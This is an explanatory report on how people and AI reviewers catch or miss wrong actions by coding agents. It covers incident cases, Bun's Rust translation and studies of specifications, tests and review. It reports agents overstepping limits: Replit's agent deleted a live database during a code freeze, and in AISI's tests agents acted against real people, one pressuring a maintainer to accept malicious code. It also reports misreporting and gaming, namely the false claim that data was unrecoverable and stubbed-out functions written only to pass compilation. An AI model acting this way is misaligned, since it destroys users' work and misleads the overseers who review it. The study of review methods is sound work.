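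A complete record helps only if the reader notices what is in it. In the same survey, 51% of respondents said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, professionals reviewing short programs typically found half of the planted faults.

Reviewing the specification seems better for catching mistakes about purpose, while reviewing the code seems better for catching unrequested changes. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 70.1% say they watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. That is a reasonable compromise if they can tell which work is risky, but a short nightly job that tidies up old accounts could harm the business without looking risky.

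In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers also wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and the researchers recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. The person would then answer a short question instead of reviewing a long document or a diff. But an agent can ask only about ambiguities it notices, and the coffee company's agent used the login column to decide who was "inactive" without asking what the word meant.

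## Cases in which review caught or missed a wrong action

Surveys and usage logs combine the answers and approvals of many people, while a case report follows a single request, often in enough detail to show what a person could have seen before the action took effect. It can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is, because people report failures more often than successes. Suppose agents propose 100 disastrous commands and reviewers stop 95 of them. If the news covers four of the five misses but only one of the catches, readers will see four times as many failures as successes. Other failures never become public because nobody notices that the agent misunderstood the request.

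### Requests in Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and has published adapted examples from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep some on their own computers (local branches) and others on a shared server (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and deleted those that matched. The user may have meant only the local branches.

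In this case, the agent deleted the branches it meant to delete, but it had misread the request. A reviewer approving the command could have noticed that it applied to the shared server. But if the command contained a pattern instead of a list of names, the reviewer would have had to run the pattern to learn which branches the command would delete.

In another example, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It had understood the request well enough, but it assumed that the job with the closest name was the user's. Anthropic points out that it could have been somebody else's.

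A person has an advantage over an automated approver in this case. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so it can't determine whether the agent looked a job's name up or invented it. The user might recognise that the name is wrong, but only if they read it and remember what the job was called.

In a third case, from Anthropic's list of actions that its classifier stopped inside the company, the request was clear but the action contradicted it. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that grants full administrative control over the whole account. An approver could find this error by comparing the role's permissions with the request, but they would need to know or look up what the role allows, because its name alone may not make that clear.

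If nobody had stopped the action, the mistake might have lasted a long time. The person who asked for billing access would have opened the billing pages, found that they worked and had no reason to complain, because the test a user is most likely to try does not reveal excessive permissions.

Anthropic chose these examples to explain and promote a product, but they are useful because the requests are ordinary. A developer might type any of them several times a month without thinking of it as a specification.

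### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted a live database although the user had declared a code freeze, telling it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software startups. He was using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, as Tom's Hardware recounts.

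Lemkin's request was clear. He told the agent to get human review, but apparently nothing outside the agent enforced that instruction, so he had no chance to refuse the deletion. A permission prompt imposed by the software would have given him that chance, though many of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment would have approved the command anyway.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He could have checked this claim about the environment without reading any code. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state and undoes database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent instead. Replit recovered his data, according to the reposted article.

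Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The agent gave that explanation when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. The Register's report, held in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), presents them as his claims. Replit's chief executive did respond publicly, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). Lemkin was well known and posted about the incident as it unfolded, but a less prominent customer might have restored the database and told nobody.

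### Outages at Amazon

In early 2026 the Financial Times linked several outages at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon disputed much of its reporting. The first dispute was over a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to The Stack, four employees told the newspaper that Amazon's Kiro agent had caused the incident by pushing code to production (the live system). According to Futurism, they said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. They also said that in this outage and an earlier one, the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person.

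Amazon blamed user error. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to view their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts of the December incident can both be largely right. An agent may have made the harmful change, and the engineer's role may have allowed a change it should have blocked. On Amazon's account, the fault was a false assumption about the environment. A person who approved the agent's command could have understood it fully without knowing how much the role permitted. Any developer tool could have caused the same problem, as Amazon says, but an agent that acts often and quickly has more chances to run into a badly configured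 permission. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would supply the second approval that the employees said was missing.

The second dispute was about Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week in March, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

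Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. This is a narrow use of the word "cause", since several things had to go wrong, as with the aircraft in Warsaw, and the bad advice was one of them.

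The engineer made an error of commission by following the advice. Checking the action against the advice, or the advice against the wiki, would not have revealed the mistake, because all three presumably agreed. The engineer needed to know that the wiki no longer described the system. A second reviewer who knew how the system currently worked could have helped, but not one who consulted the same page.

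Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in its own post, called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. But Roytburg also cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. He wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

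NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before release. The rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it depends on how important the system is, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Such a rule may also be better than requiring sign-off only for AI-written code. Under Amazon's account, the faulty action in March involved no AI-written code, so that requirement would not have covered it.

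### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and pressured a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge and ran the test 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, and the attempt on the open-source project was the most serious case.

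AISI traces the behaviour partly to its own instructions. In some runs, an error in the setup made the challenge appear solvable only by going outside the intended limits. But agents also did so in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the tests don't show how often the models would exceed their limits in normal use.

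The maintainer's decision was easier than the one many reviewers face, because malicious code, like the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, is wrong regardless of what anyone wanted. The code also came from outside the project, and maintainers are used to rejecting strangers' contributions, which doesn't stop anyone's work. A developer who has asked an agent to finish a task has more reason to approve the result.

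This success became public because AISI was already investigating the incident. Otherwise, the only record of the refusal would have been a closed pull request. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier, and it doesn't treat the refusal as proof that review works.

### Translating Bun without reading every line

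In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, accepted a change too large for him to read in full. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. He wanted to move Bun to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days while he supervised. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the final change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a year of full-time work.

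Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and could run against either version of Bun. On one Linux system they made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner waited until the whole suite passed on every supported platform, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. No tests were skipped or deleted. These tests were better evidence than the two tests the coffee company's agent wrote for its own deletion job, because they predated the translation and recorded how Bun was supposed to behave.

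At least two copies of Claude also checked every change for faults before it went in. They saw the diff but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one case they found code that handed a block of memory to another part of the program and then freed it too early, which could have caused a crash. The compiler had accepted that code. The reviewers were the same model as the author, so they could have shared its mistakes, but not seeing its reasoning at least kept them from being persuaded by it.

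Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any coding began, and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the work, he read samples of the output, compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code himself.

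This supervision caught a misreading of Sumner's request. He had asked the agents to make every part of the program compile. Claude did so by "stubbing out" functions that had errors, which means replacing their contents with placeholders that do nothing useful. This met the literal request, since empty functions can compile. Claude had also begun writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject code that needed such a comment, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

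Sumner also caught an error about the environment. Several agents shared one working copy of the code, and some used commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Those commands are reasonable for a programmer working alone, but here they interfered with other agents' work, so he banned them.

After Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, people found things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. His post of 8 July lists 19 known faults of this kind, all fixed by then. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the Zig version did some necessary work inside a check called `assert`. Someone comparing the two versions side by side would have seen a nearly identical line in the Rust version, but it used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the released program along with everything inside it. The work was still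 done in developers' test builds but not in the release, so an automatic page-reloading feature broke for some users.

Another fault was visible in the code. An agent had set a limit to 64, and a comment beside it marked the value as temporary. Nobody replaced it, so the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests evidently did not include a project large enough to reveal the problem, but a person who read that line and its comment might well have asked about it.

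The count of 19 covers less than two months, before the official release of the new version. Claude Code had already been using the translation since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it was in use but is little evidence of its quality. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models for the translation, so he had reasons to present the work favourably. But he also published the code and the causes of several faults.

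Later automated testing ran Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files and code, 100 billion times on generated input. It found more to fix and led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one, so matching the old program exactly would not have made Bun reliable.

Sumner's request was unusually easy to check, because he wanted the new program to do what the old one did. If the tests left a question open, he or an agent could look at the Zig code. The coffee company's manager had no earlier deletion job to compare with the new one.

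## Trials of ways to put the intent before the reviewer

Without an older program to compare the new code with, a reviewer needs another statement of what the person wanted. Several research groups have had a model turn a request into something short, such as an example or a rule, for a person to accept or reject. Others have given AI reviewers a company's written rules, or measured how many bugs AI reviewers could find that people miss.

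### Scoring a specification before any code exists

Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating an informal request into statements that a computer can check, such as a few tests, postconditions (rules that a function's output must satisfy) or a full logical specification for use in proofs. Models can write useful statements of this kind. Their postconditions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri also proposes two measures that can identify bad statements before the user has to judge them.

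Both measures use a set of tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. A specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every correct output. A tool then alters the correct outputs, and completeness is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. The altered outputs stand in for the results of faulty programs, so completeness can be measured before anyone writes the function.

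Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a model proposes this specification:

for every i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

This specification requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the same numbers as the input. For the test input [3, 1, 2], it accepts the correct output, [1, 2, 3]. The table shows whether the specification also accepts five altered outputs, first on its own and then with two further rules added.

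| Altered output | Ascending order only | Plus "same length as the input" | Plus "each number appears as often as in the input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 2] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 2] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Completeness | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

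Under the first specification, a proof checker would certify a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list is never out of order.

The scores depend on the choice of tests and alterations. If the tool had only swapped numbers, the first specification would have scored 100%. A model might also require each number to be strictly greater than the one before. That rule is sound on this test, but it would reject [1, 2, 2], the correct answer for [2, 1, 2]. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) notes that a verifier can certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and fail a correct one if it is too strong.

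Experts overlook gaps like the one in the sorting example. Lahiri describes a model-written specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with none repeated, but did not require it to include every shared element, so here too an empty list would satisfy the specification. Across the whole evaluation, the automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

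Somebody still has to supply the correct outputs. If the person wanted the largest number first and nobody asked, a specification can score perfectly against tests that are wrong. The coffee company's rule about logins would score well on both measures if the same agent wrote the tests.

Later work has made specifications easier to test against examples. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), earlier methods for Lean, a language for writing proofs, turned each test into a theorem that a computer had to prove. *AuXSpec* instead uses postconditions that run as code, and *Verus-SpecGym* compiles specifications for a different proof system into executable checks.

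Other tools help people write specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested one such tool with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. The students succeeded in 85.7% of their tasks. The researchers supplied tests that would pass only with a correct specification, so the students did not have to decide what the functions were for.

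### Approving tests instead of reading code

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities. A model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, picks the test that best divides the candidates, and asks the user whether its expected output is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and may ask about another test.

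TiCoder chooses a test by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. If three of six candidates pass and three fail, the test scores 1, and either answer removes half of them. If five pass and one fails, it scores 0.2. If all six pass or all six fail, it scores 0.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people, most of them PhD students and the rest from Microsoft. Lahiri, who worked on the study, later described all 15 as professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five candidate programs, four of them wrong, and participants had to say which one, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked them to approve or reject two tests, and the third asked them to supply the expected output for the same two inputs. Participants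 could run the code with all three assistants.

| | No questions | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported workload, 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only for approving or rejecting tests. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported workload, and neither had a significant effect on time.

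One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users need a way to skip a question. They also warn that people might have approved a test that wrongly gave 3 as the answer.

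The conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each ruled out one or two wrong programs, and they answered participants' questions about what the function should do. A larger evaluation used simulated users who always gave the right answer. With GPT-4, the top-ranked program was correct for 67% of the problems on one benchmark before any answers and 82% after one. The abstract reports an average gain of 46 percentage points after five answers across all the models, but the average calculated from the paper's table is about 33.

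For the coffee company, an ideal question would be whether to delete an account that last logged in 400 days ago but paid yesterday. The manager could answer immediately. But TiCoder would give that test a high score only if some candidates used payments and others used logins. If every candidate used logins, they would all delete the account and the test would score 0. The method is therefore least likely to reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, and a shared misunderstanding is quite possible when one model writes them all.

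### Judging a general rule

People seem to find a general rule harder to judge than an example. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, with a description and a model-written postcondition for each. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition was too. Half of the postconditions were wrong, meaning they would reject some correct outputs.

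Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is better than guessing overall. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. More experienced programmers did no better.

The biggest difference was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For this function, 92% of participants recognised the correct postcondition as correct, but only 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong. The wrong postcondition compared the result with a list that could still contain repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the wrong postcondition requires [1, 1].

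Explanations in ordinary language did not improve accuracy overall. Participants did worse when an explanation left out part of the rule than when it matched the rule exactly, and an incomplete explanation made them more confident than no explanation. These results cast doubt on whether a manager could approve a formal rule by reading the model's summary of it.

A rule can also be correct but incomplete, like the first sorting specification. Participants rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch.

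The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably write fewer wrong ones. But the study measured how people respond to a wrong postcondition, which a better model doesn't necessarily change. The participants also had the code and a description, so they were comparing two statements and did not have to ask themselves what they wanted.

In a follow-up, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a postcondition wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. A tool could find such examples for them, for instance by showing that the first sorting specification accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. Neither this study nor TiCoder's tested whether people would catch more wrong postconditions that way.

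### Reviewing against a company's rules

People can also write their rules down once and have a model check every change against them. In *SGCR*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried this on a Java project in live use at HiThink Research, a Chinese company. Experienced developers wrote 140 rules covering code quality, security, performance and the company's business.

The system reviews each change in two ways. In one, several copies of a model compare the code with the rules, and another model merges their comments. In the other, a model first reviews the code without the rules. The system then looks up relevant rules for each suspected problem, and more copies of the model decide whether the problem is real. Wang and colleagues added this second review because a model that starts with a checklist may miss problems it would otherwise catch.

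In a comparison with 200 participants, developers adopted 117 of the system's 279 suggestions (42%), compared with 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without the rules. The rate was 37% with only the first kind of review and 29% with only the second.

The adoption rate shows that developers found more of the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the system missed. Some of the 162 comments that developers ignored may also have been correct. One of the main concerns among the 15 developers who gave detailed feedback was the work of maintaining the rules.

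These rules describe what the company always wants, but a particular request may need more. At the coffee company, a rule such as "never delete the account of a paying customer" could have led a reviewer to stop the deletion job, but somebody would have had to write it first, probably after an earlier accident. The website's owner could not have learned from any standing rule that "remove inactive users" was a poor way to ask for a shorter mailing list.

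### A specification that the operator skimmed

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) went much further and had no human review of the code. He is the only developer of a coding tool with about 718,000 lines of code, in which closing a panel during an AI request also stopped the request. He wanted the request to continue, so that he could reopen the panel and find everything as if he had never closed it. The existing code assumed throughout that the panel stayed open.

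An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification from Abenhaïm's request and one further exchange about its scope. In 14 refinement passes, new sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files the agent expected to change grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the 55-page specification, and the agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours. In 17 verification passes, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 more corrections. The final change touched 189 files. The work took three days and cost $2,430.

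Abenhaïm ran the program for the first time after the last pass, and it did what he wanted. He reports no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The project's older tests, which covered existing behaviour, still passed. He revised one interface decision after the release.

This is a single case with no comparison, reported by someone whose company distributes the agent. He published the session logs, but the code is private. The 17 passes are also weaker evidence than they may appear. Verification stopped after two passes in a row found nothing, but the number of corrections had not fallen steadily. There were two in pass 5 but 13 in pass 8, and four in each of passes 12 to 14 but ten in pass 15. The two empty passes show that this model had stopped finding faults, and a different reviewer might have found more.

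The refinement passes checked the specification against the old code, and the verification passes checked the new code against the specification, so none of the 31 passes compared anything with what Abenhaïm wanted. He judged the intent himself when he wrote the request, agreed the scope and skimmed the specification, and again when he used the program. As its developer and a user, he would notice if a reopened panel looked wrong. A colleague who knew less about the purpose might not, and would need to read the specification more carefully.

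The specification takes less time to read than the code, but getting people to read it carefully is still a problem. The change added about 23,700 lines, which would take about 47 hours to read at 500 lines an hour. The 55-page specification would take perhaps a few hours, yet the person who most wanted the change and understood it best only skimmed it. People do object to some descriptions of planned work, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. But a 55-page specification takes much more reading than a plan, and in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people missed half of the faults in single-rule specifications.

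### AI reviewers beside people

An AI reviewer can read everything, including pages a person would skim. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code for the people rating it. It was trained partly on bugs that people had deliberately put into code. Today's review agents can also search the rest of a project and run the program.

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs such agents find. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had found about half of the bugs before the merge, and people discovered the rest afterwards. The agents saw the change, its description and the surrounding project, but nobody told them there was a bug. They listed their findings in order of severity, and three AI models judged whether any finding matched the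 known bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost about $3.

Yang and colleagues calculate, without testing them together, that people and the best agent would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had caught half of them, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The calculation assumes that people would still catch their half when working with the agent. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, an AI review changed where people looked, so they might miss some of those bugs.

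The benchmark has no false-alarm rate, because researchers can't tell whether a comment about something other than the known bug is wrong. In 100 reviews, Opus 5 would make about 627 comments, and in about 77 of those reviews one of its first ten comments would identify the known bug. A person would have to decide whether each of the remaining comments, more than 500, describes a real bug that nobody had recorded, makes a minor point or is mistaken.

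The agents did up to 25.5 percentage points worse on 800 tasks from two large private projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private projects were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Even the private tasks probably include few misunderstandings of purpose. When the researchers checked a sample of the benchmark's bugs, they counted a bug as valid only if a reviewer could detect it from the available context. A misunderstanding that nobody noticed could not appear in the benchmark.

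An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the code's writer. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do, and the models took these as evidence that it did. An agent that misreads a request can write a confident description of the wrong behaviour, and the reviewing agent may believe it. Running the code would be one way to check, but the agents did this in only about 8% of their steps.

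Yang and colleagues found that combining three reviews by different models worked no better than combining three by the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol alone put the known bug in its first five findings in about 57% of cases. Combining three of its reviews raised this to about 61%, and combining three reviews by different models raised it to about 60%. Using different models should help if they make different mistakes, but these models may have missed the same bugs, or the agent that merged the reviews may have dropped some correct findings. Much of the benchmark's code predates coding agents, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a model reviews its own work.

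Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. As a vision for future tools, Kamalı and colleagues propose a process in which agents do much of the routine review and people make the key decisions. The process would carry the reasons for a change from one stage to the next, giving reviewers more to go on than the writer's description.

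### What each method asks of the person

The table compares the methods on the coffee company's job, which deletes paying subscribers because they never log in.

| Method | What the person has to do | When it would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a specification with tests | Supply or confirm correct outputs | If one of the tests is a subscriber who pays but never logs in |
| TiCoder | Answer a few yes-or-no questions | If the candidate programs treat such a subscriber differently |
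| Judging a postcondition | Decide whether a general rule is right | If the person thinks of such a subscriber while reading |
| Review against company rules | Write the rules and keep them up to date | If a rule already protects paying customers |
| Specification first | Read a long document, then try the result | If the person spots the rule in the document, or after the job has run |
| AI reviewer | Judge several comments on each change | If the agent learns how renewals work and questions the rule |

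TiCoder requires the least work from the person, and its questions are the easiest for someone who can't program. That makes it attractive for a manager, despite the small trial. But its questions cover only the cases the model generated, and the tasks so far have been single functions. Lahiri lists real systems, with their side effects and dependencies, among the unsolved problems. He adds that most software work changes existing code, so a specification also has to cover what should stay the same. A few examples of the new behaviour would not reveal that an agent had removed the exemption for service accounts.

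In the trials of TiCoder and of postconditions, the researchers had already decided what each function should do, so they could grade the answers but learned nothing about requests whose meaning was unsettled. Abenhaïm had his own purpose, and he could safely finish checking whether the program served it by using the program, because a badly restored panel does little harm. The coffee company's manager would have to run the deletion job on a copy of the database to check it that way without losing customers' accounts.
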